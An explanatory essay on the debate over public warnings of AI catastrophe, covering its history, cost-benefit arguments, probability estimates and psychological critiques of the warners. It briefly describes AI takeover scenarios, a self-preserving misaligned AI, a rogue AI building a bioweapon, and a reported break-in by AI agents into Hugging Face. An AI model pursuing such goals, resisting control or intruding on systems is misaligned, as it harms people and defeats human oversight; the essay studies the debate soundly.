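# Is Public Talk of AI Catastrophe Useful, and What Do Its Critics Owe?

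## What is the argument about, and how did it begin?

For decades, some researchers have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause mass death, perhaps human extinction. Others in the field think this is unlikely, or that nobody has made the case for it. A separate dispute is about the warnings themselves. Supporters see them as ordinary caution about a powerful technology. Critics say they frighten people without doing any good, suit the companies that sell AI, or draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

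Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or more, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk covers the catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Humanity would survive other catastrophes, such as the one Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described in September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the entire internet. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

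People in the technology world also share estimates of p(doom), which the journalist Jesse Singal explains in *Will AI Kill You?* as the probability that the machines now being built will doom our species. Two people who both answer "10 percent" may still disagree, because one may mean extinction within ten years and the other a permanent loss of control at any date. Opponents often call those who give high figures "doomers". *Warner* is a more neutral word for someone who argues in public that AI may cause a catastrophe.

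The usual argument that AI could be dangerous even if nobody builds it to do harm starts from goals. Developers train a system to pursue whatever task it receives, and a capable system works out subgoals for itself. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, thinks such a system may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if no bad actor controls it. The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips without any ill will. Operators can switch off a weak system and try again, but they may not get the chance with one that outthinks them. Two further premises add to the concern. The first is that nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers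 call alignment. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The second is that AI might learn to design better AI, and repeat the process faster than people could check the results. A skeptic can reject the argument at any of these steps.

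### Three questions that run together

People who argue about AI catastrophe are usually arguing about several questions at once. One is whether the risk is real, which depends on the machines and the people who make them. The evidence includes how current systems behave, how quickly they improve and how well alignment methods work. Another is whether public talk of the risk does good, which depends on what readers, legislators, investors and rival laboratories do after hearing it. Even if the risk is real, a warning might do harm by persuading a government to race for the dangerous technology before a rival gets it. Security rules adopted because of a mistaken warning might still turn out to be useful for other reasons.

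Another question is what each side must show. People who warn of catastrophe may have to prove the danger before anyone restricts AI, or companies may have to prove safety before they build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander disagree about whether critics can just find the warnings unconvincing or must also offer an alternative, such as a different probability or policy.

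The warners' opponents are a mixed group too. A *risk skeptic* holds that AI catastrophe is unlikely or that warners have not made their case. A *critic of the talk* holds that public emphasis on catastrophe does harm, however likely catastrophe is. Many people are both. In Prospect, for example, the science writer Philip Ball doubts the picture of intelligence behind the warnings and complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate.

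A post at the political news site Talking Points Memo calls extinction "a wildly unhelpful prism" for thinking about AI "even if it is a very real risk". The post argues that extinction makes every lesser disaster seem minor, including those people can picture and prepare for, such as a rogue system that locks everyone out of the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims whom the post quotes, takes nearly the opposite view. He judged that a warning from a departing Anthropic researcher exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but he still valued it as a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on two leading laboratories. Whether such warnings are useful is therefore a separate question from whether they are accurate, and evidence on one would not settle the other.

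### From the 2009 panel to the 2025 book

Scientists were trying to manage public anxiety about AI well before there were chatbots. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel of 25 researchers to study the field's long-term future. The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention the statistician I. J. Good's writings on an "intelligence explosion" alongside films and science fiction. The panel was to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

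The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and its chairs published their interim findings that August. According to Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panelists were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. One group of them recommended outreach about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and renewed attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This advice about public communication relied on the judgment that the risk was low.

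The panelists wanted to keep the subject open. Some asked for technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly, which might also show how likely one was, and the panel generally supported research on verifying how complex systems behave. The chairs proposed to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but said little more than that progress in AI had been fairly graceful and that its practitioners found the pace somewhat disappointing.

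In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. If the panel was reassured because progress was slow, faster progress was a fair reason to withdraw that reassurance.

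By then the warnings had reached a wider public, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and through remarks by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded with a prize. Each year it held a "Luddite Award" for what it considered the worst anti-technology ideas, and in January 2016 ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won, with 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees. (Campaigners against "killer robots" were also on the list.)

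The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. But he argued that doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public, which is likely to erode support for AI research and adoption. In the announcement, he called the scenarios "sci-fi" but gave no argument that they were false and no figures for lost support. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from a computing society, replied that not all innovation is good, which is true but does not address Atkinson's claim about how the warnings affect funding.

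In 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, people warning of AI catastrophe turned to collecting signatures in large numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the institute later counted 31,810.

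On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a shorter statement, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the heads of two companies building the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

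Signatories of the March letter asked for a policy, but those who signed the May statement asked for nothing in particular, so people who favored opposed policies could sign it. The organizers said openly that their aim was public discussion itself. They explained in a preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of positions that a person can safely hold in politics. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said more plainly that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", a remark quoted in Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. An editorial in *Nature* that year called for attention to present harms instead.

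Two years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Singal notes that it became a bestseller. The title is a conditional statement and gives no probability.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread he posted on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely believe it might kill everyone before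 the decade is out. He thought preventing a global race might take measures as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and mentioned no plans to leave in his posts, replied that Coxon was correct about the belief. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

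The thread added less evidence about whether the risk is real than the excitement suggested. Coxon was reporting what people inside the companies think, and he was well placed to know. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. This supports his sincerity but has little bearing on the odds of catastrophe. Nolan presented Hubinger's figure alongside a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question concerned loss of control. The figures are only loosely comparable, because Hubinger's was a minimum, for extinction alone, within ten years.

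On the BBC's *Newsnight* the next evening, Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate", though he said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1 percent, but someone with no way to estimate a risk has no obvious ground for ruling that figure out. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's numbers rested on neither science nor research. In a later interview with *The Guardian*, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* summarizes in Chinese, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. On that reading, the figure is closer to a warning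 than a measurement, and Huang is right about its basis but misses its purpose.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the post at 142 million views by 10 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI with a similar complaint in 2024, his post drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg credits the timing, above all the public's turn against data centers. He also cites what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon.

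Politicians responded within two days. Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from laboratory staff. Democrats led it, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, who said he was working on a bill. Congress was already uneasy after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face two months earlier, so it is hard to say how much of the response was due to Coxon. The European Union called for global rules the same week (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). President Donald Trump's concern was losing to China. When reporters asked him on 10 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any", according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*.

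Critics of the talk responded just as quickly. A writer in Salon described it as "an accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch" and quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who thinks stories of a machine god distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to lay off workers. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated Hubinger's admission as a threat. Neither response depends on whether "more than 10 percent" is too high.

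The least settled question was what each side had to prove. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but also called it reckless not to take them seriously, because the people giving them see models that the public has not seen. Ball rejects that deference. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where the claims came from, and that they assumed the makers of a technology must know best. Trump went further than a skeptic needs to when, on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy", as ABC News reported. A skeptic can say only that Coxon and Hubinger have not made their case, but someone who alleges a hoax is accusing people of deceit and has to support that accusation.

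## Is talking about the risk ordinary prudence?

Many people who warn about AI say they are only doing what careful people do about any serious danger. They argue that a catastrophe caused by AI could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and that nobody can show the chance of one is negligible. They say some precautions would lower that chance without being too burdensome, but these take years to prepare, so people who wait for proof may start too late. They conclude that people should start now, and most add that people should also say publicly why.

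*The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on a forum for people interested in doing the most good, argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that "we can't be confident humanity would survive". This is a lower bar than a 1 percent chance of extinction, because technology that people aren't confident of surviving may turn out to be harmless.

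### Insurance, moon rockets and asteroids

The most familiar comparison is with insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and it is just as reasonable to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe one thinks unlikely. But insurers set premiums from records of many past fires, and AI catastrophe has no such records. No disaster has ever killed at least 5 billion people, so the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate the risk of one from near misses, statistical models and trends. They call their estimates for AI the most speculative. Insurance also pays only after the loss, when nobody may be left to collect, so a smoke alarm is a closer comparison because it can prevent the deaths.

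When people tell Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, that talking about AI risk is scaremongering, he answers that it is "safety engineering". His example, in VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, is NASA, which worked systematically through everything that could go wrong with Apollo 11 before the launch. He is right that listing failures is no sign of gloom, since NASA's planners did it because they wanted the astronauts to come home. But they had a particular rocket, and they could fire its engines on the ground and fly it without a crew. Aircraft and reactor engineers can also test their designs, but nobody has a design for a superintelligence.

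In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) considers a version of this objection, that nobody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. He replies that AI was already well past that stage, with over 100 million people using ChatGPT. He adds that some rules do not depend on the details of a technology. The international regime for biological agents, for example, applies whichever pathogen somebody might use, and governments could license and audit AI developers without knowing what the next system will look like. The second reply is better, because engineers can test a popular chatbot, but a much more capable system might differ from it in the ways that matter most. The comparison with engineering has improved since then, because developers can now study real failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, but they still cannot test the future systems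 that worry them.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if a large asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives, and the same is true of AI. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, so they would know it was coming and roughly what it would take to deflect it. The economist Robin Hanson objects in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of distant AI systems. If so, we may not know how to make them safer either.

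Russell also answers Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell says a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is fair, because companies are spending heavily to build very capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Time's *Stuart Russell* retells another of his analogies, in which an alien civilization emails humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an out-of-office reply. This joke is less useful in an argument because it relies on the belief that very capable AI is coming, which skeptics dispute.

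### When a precaution is worth its cost

The prudence argument can be written as an inequality. A precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the precaution removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 percent, r is 5 percent and L is 8 billion lives. The precaution saves 4 million lives in expectation, or on average over many imagined repetitions. If p is one in a million, it saves 400. To compare these figures with the precaution's cost, we need a dollar value for preventing a death. The lowest value that Shulman and Thornley take from the US Department of Transportation is $7 million. If we apply it to everyone on Earth, the precaution is worth $28 trillion when p is 1 percent and $2.8 billion when p is one in a million.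 A modest research program could pass the test even at one in a million, but a long worldwide halt to AI development probably could not.

Shulman and Thornley apply a cost-benefit test for the United States to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $646 billion after discounting for the delay. The package passes even though the calculation places no value on future generations. But the 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, and the package would fail on the same assumptions if the true figure were below about 0.06. Only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the result is little evidence of whether AI measures would pass on their own.

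The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a similar formula for the share of national income worth spending:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1 percent risk, and a value of life equal to 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8 percent, so it could be worth spending nearly 2 percent of national income. Across 10 million simulations of his full model with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent.

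In a third of the simulations, however, the best level of spending was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and Jones's other baseline assumptions are unchanged, any spending is a waste. So a huge potential loss does not automatically justify a precaution. Nobody has measured how effective spending on AI safety is, so Jones uses a wide range of guesses. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

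### From precautions to public talk

Even if precautions are worthwhile, public warnings may not be. A laboratory can test its models and a government can fund alignment research without any public discussion of extinction. The 2009 AAAI panel supported research on verifying complex systems, while some of its members wanted to reassure the public. Talk counts as a precaution only if it makes r positive, either by reducing the risk directly or by leading to something else that does.

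The commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, accepts the case for precautions but worries about talking about the risk. He lists eight reasons why AI might not kill everyone, such as alignment being easy or research stalling. He gives each a probability, which he says he made up, and calculates an 88 percent chance that at least one is right. He reduces the remaining 12 percent to a 4 percent chance of a preventable catastrophe by discounting cases in which people could do nothing or politics would stop them. He thinks this is high enough for people to work on the problem, but he also sees "a cost to freaking people out" and would rather they looked for technical fixes than lobbied for government control.

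Public talk may help because competitors find it hard to slow down alone. Each company might accept a delay if the others did, but it can't learn what the others would accept from a private memo by its own engineers. A warning that everyone has heard makes a common rule easier to propose. Shulman and Thornley also describe a "winner's curse". If several developers estimate the danger and some guess too low, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that guessed lowest. Public discussion at least lets that developer hear what the others think. Talk may also help governments reach a treaty, which Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, thinks needs a common interest and a way to check compliance. Governments have to understand the risk before they can see the common interest, and talk may help them understand it. But talk doesn't make compliance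 easier to check, and it could also persuade a government to race, in which case r would be negative.

Another reason to talk about the risk is consent. Unlike test pilots, most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to take the risk. Tegmark said in Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* that the subject cannot be left to "computer geeks like myself, because it affects everybody". This reason has some force even if talk does not reduce the risk, because people have a claim to know what others are doing to them. But people cannot give informed consent if they hear only about the danger, so anyone who warns on these grounds should also be candid about the benefits and about how uncertain the estimates are.

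Talking about the risk may also help people find mistakes. Steven Pinker has argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will take care of serious AI risks, so no one needs to call attention to them. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Russell is right, but the people who most need to hear about a fault are those who can fix it. In 1986 engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, and managers launched it anyway. It might have helped if the engineers had warned the public, or if the managers had listened. The case for going public is strongest when insiders have raised a problem privately and failed to get it fixed. Publishing a warning also lets critics find mistakes in its argument.

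Companies also have too little reason to take precautions on their own. An AI developer keeps much of the profit from moving fast but would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a global catastrophe. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Bengio compares AI with fossil fuels and with thalidomide, a drug with terrible side effects, both of which companies sold because they were profitable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a passage that describes a similar problem for individuals, who notice no benefit when they pay to reduce an extinction risk. Laws are the usual remedy, but legislators seldom act on a danger unless people talk about it.

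None of these reasons shows how large r is, or that one more warning would increase it much. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objected that AI risk is no longer neglected, since major companies, universities and some governments already work on it. If so, another general warning may have little effect, but a specific report of something legislators did not know could still matter a lot.

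### Bengio's conditional claims

A single figure for p does not show what people disagree about. In his FAQ of 24 June 2023, Bengio breaks p down into four claims and asks readers to give each one a probability. All four claims assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
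- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defenses will still protect us.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

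The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Bengio gives no values of his own, but if A is 50 percent, B and C are 20 percent each, and D is 80 percent, the middle part is 36 percent and the whole is 3.6 percent. Someone who agrees about everything else but gives our defenses a 99 percent chance of working gets 0.18 percent, twenty times lower. These two people could argue about "the risk of AI" without noticing that they disagree only about defenses. The result is not quite a p(doom), because Bengio counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic.

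An obvious objection to Claim D is that it mentions only existing defenses, when defenders should have powerful AI too by the time anyone can build a superhuman AI. Bengio agrees that good AI could help, but says we would probably need to solve alignment first. In 2024 he added that attackers may have the advantage, since a rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once.

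Splitting up a probability can also make it look more exact than it is. Hanania admits that he could divide his reasons for optimism further and get a lower risk. A reader replied that one could just as well list all the ways AI might kill us and conclude that we are almost certainly doomed. Bengio's formula avoids the worst of this problem because it includes both steps that must all happen and alternatives where any one is enough, but the probabilities that go into it still have to be estimated separately.

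His later essay, published on 9 July 2024, answers reasons people give for dismissing the risk. Some say that AI only predicts the next word or will never be conscious. Bengio replies that the important things are a system's abilities and goals. Others think human-level AI is decades away. He says that nobody can be sure of this, and that laws and treaties also take years or decades. Some expect companies to build only well-behaved AI, or existing laws to restrain them. He points out that companies already find loopholes in the law, and says a superhuman AI would probably find more. Others say it is too late to contain the technology, but he thinks even partly reducing the chance of catastrophe would be worthwhile.

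These replies work well against anyone certain there is no danger, but they do less to show that the danger is large. Bengio's main point, that alignment is still unsolved, is a good reason not to set p at zero, but it does not establish whether p is 1 percent or 30. He thinks we should have very strong evidence before we stop worrying, and whether that demand is justified is a question about standards of proof.

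### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as if God exists, because the reward is infinite if we are right and we lose little if we are wrong. But an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is, so the same reasoning would also support belief in rival gods. Critics think people who warn of AI catastrophe do something similar by making the loss, L, so large that its probability, p, hardly matters.

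The problem arises even when L is finite. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) applies cost-benefit analysis to the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. It values each of about 6 billion lives at $5 million, for a total loss of $30 quadrillion. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster then has an expected cost of $30 million. With probabilities this small, the error in an estimate can easily be larger than the estimate. A precaution might also have a similarly small chance of causing a disaster, and nobody could tell which risk was bigger, so we would not know whether r in the inequality was positive.

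Bengio replies that the probabilities for AI are not tiny. He cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm, and says we need not treat the loss as infinite. This answers the comparison with Pascal if 5 percent is roughly right. But Shulman and Thornley note that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording, and Bengio himself says that such polls cannot drive policy alone. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that public policy should prepare for several scenarios (openparliament.ca).

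Nate Soares answers more bluntly that people who warn about AI, as he does, do not claim that the risk is tiny. He says they damage their own case when they argue as if it were, and that someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should say so instead of arguing "even if the chance is very small". This advice is sensible because many people have learned to ignore appeals to small chances with high stakes, which they often hear, including from people selling get-rich-quick schemes. It is also more honest to state the risk one believes in.

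Soares went too far, though, in suggesting that almost nobody who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a well-known exception. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), treat his estimates as consistent with about 1 percent, the bottom of the range among AI experts. They calculate that society should still be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid such a risk. Their figure assumes that the money would eliminate the danger, which no one can promise. Still, people ordinarily pay to reduce risks of 1 percent, and the comparison with Pascal applies only to someone who would make the same argument about a one-in-a-billion risk.

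### The cost of delay

A precaution that slows AI down also delays whatever good AI would do. That loss belongs in C, and it can include lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, only for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, more than the 4 million lives that the precaution in the earlier example saves. If the delay removed 10 percent of the risk instead of 5, it would save 8 million lives and be worth it. Counting lives this way somewhat favors speed, because many of the people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too.

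Bengio says it may be better to find the cure for cancer a bit later than to risk everyone's death. That is easiest to accept if the delay is short and people use it to make AI safer. Economists who have modeled the trade-off reach quite different answers. Jones says he was surprised to find, in an earlier paper, that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post extending that paper, shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline case, by contrast, developing AI is worth a one-off risk of extinction only if the risk is below 0.28 percent, even though they assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year.

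Some people who warn of AI catastrophe also consider the dangers of delay. Tegmark told Vice that stopping technology would be a "suicide recipe", because humanity would eventually face an asteroid or a supervolcano without the means to survive it. But those disasters are unlikely to happen in the next few years, so they are a reason not to give up on advanced AI altogether, but only a weak reason to hurry.

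Nuclear power is the usual example of the harm fear can do. Hanania calls it an important precedent, and worries that if people who warn about AI scare enough politicians and business leaders, they could delay a better future indefinitely. Russell draws the opposite lesson, blaming the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for curtailing the industry's growth. He notes that from 1991 to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. In his view, safety work protects a technology's benefits, because they can be lost through one bad accident.

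They could both be right, since accidents frighten people and frightened people can demand more than the accidents justify. Because the accidents and the fear came together, we cannot tell from the history of nuclear power what warnings alone would have done. That history does suggest looking at what a particular warner is asking for. Someone who worries about delay has good reason to question a call for an indefinite ban on AI development, but much less reason to object to calls for safety research or outside audits, which could go ahead while development continues.

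## Does the worry come from pessimism or neuroticism?

Some critics skip the arguments about probability and cost and attribute the warnings to the temperament of the people who give them. They think these people are pessimists, or anxious people who would have found something else to dread if nobody had invented AI.

The range of expert opinion gives this idea some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero, though both can read the same research. If the evidence doesn't settle the probability, and Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate it sensibly, temperament may be influencing their estimates.

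### Negativity bias, apocalypse and trauma

The simplest explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to notice bad news more than good news and give it more weight. Steven Pinker has used it to explain why people think the world is getting worse when by many measures it is getting better. The bias could be especially strong for AI catastrophe, because there are no accident statistics to check a gloomy guess against. Neuroticism, a stable tendency to worry and feel low, could have a similar effect. A neurotic person may find catastrophe easier to believe in than a calm person who has read the same arguments. But negativity bias and neuroticism should make people worry about most dangers, so neither explains why someone would worry about AI in particular.

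Other people compare the warnings with religion. An essay for the Social Science Research Council draws on the scholar Robert Geraci's article "Apocalyptic AI" (2008) and points out that stories about AI often have the structure of a religious apocalypse, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. But the essay's examples include Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to a paradise of robots and AI. If the resemblance to religion counts against people who expect AI to kill us, it also counts against those who expect it to free us from death.

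Michael "Valentine" Smith offered a more unusual explanation in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Smith co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization with close ties to early AI safety work. He suggests that many very smart people may carry pain from early infancy, before they had words or knew that objects continue to exist when out of sight. In his account, they can't recognize the pain as a memory, so it affects how the whole world looks to them. Their only way to cry for help is to tell other people how terrifying the world is. When others agree, it feels a little like being heard, but nobody has comforted them, so they cry louder.

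Smith's father had a simpler theory, that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world. Smith's parents had lived through predictions that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that the world would end in 2012, based on the Mayan calendar, and they reacted to each new alarm with "This again." Dismissing every alarm made them right about the false ones, but they also dismissed Al Gore's warnings about climate change, which is a real problem.

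Smith thinks there is a real concern about AI, and he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He is not sure that his trauma theory is true and admits that it would be hard to disprove. He therefore proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. One reader replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would not surprise them. Even if the forecasts turned out to be wrong, that would not show that trauma caused them, because people without trauma also get dates wrong.

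Childhood and temperament also don't easily explain why people change their minds. The AI researchers who came to take the warnings more seriously in the five years after the 2009 AAAI panel presumably had the same personalities as before. Temperament might still help explain who changed their minds first.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website. They describe themselves as much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and many other technologies. They also expect to be somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in the goodness of humanity and think the future will probably be wonderful if we avoid wiping ourselves out. In a footnote, they call themselves "realists" by disposition,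 rather than optimists or pessimists.

This is a good answer to the charge of general gloom, because a pessimist should be gloomy about more than one thing, although we have only their description of themselves. It's a weaker answer to someone like Smith, because a person can be relaxed about most dangers and still have an unreasonable fear of one. Many people who drive happily, for example, are afraid to fly.

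Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that we should count the hopeful and frightening stories and settle on a forecast in between. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent many stories of how this came about, but the prediction would still be absurd, because something so specific would come true only if powerful forces were aiming for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly specific. They are right that counting stories is a poor method. But AI companies do aim for a good outcome, while nobody aims for purple whales, so the comparison works only if the companies cannot steer their systems well enough. That is a claim about alignment, and knowing Yudkowsky and Soares's temperament does not help a reader judge it.

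### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, nor would the position be right just because she had taken it even though it cost her donations, though we might then admire her courage.

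An unreliable source usually leaves a belief unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Klement points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. To conclude that a belief is probably false, we would need a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare. Someone who expects every new technology to end in disaster is usually wrong, but we know this only because most technologies have not ended in disaster, and whether AI is like most technologies is the point in dispute.

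The origins of a belief do matter when the belief itself is supposed to be the evidence. People often argue that the worry about AI must have some basis because so many experts share it. Klement describes this form of reasoning as inferring that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. A critic can fairly answer with a better explanation, such as anxiety or pressure to conform. If the critic is right, that argument fails, though the belief may still be true and other arguments may support it.

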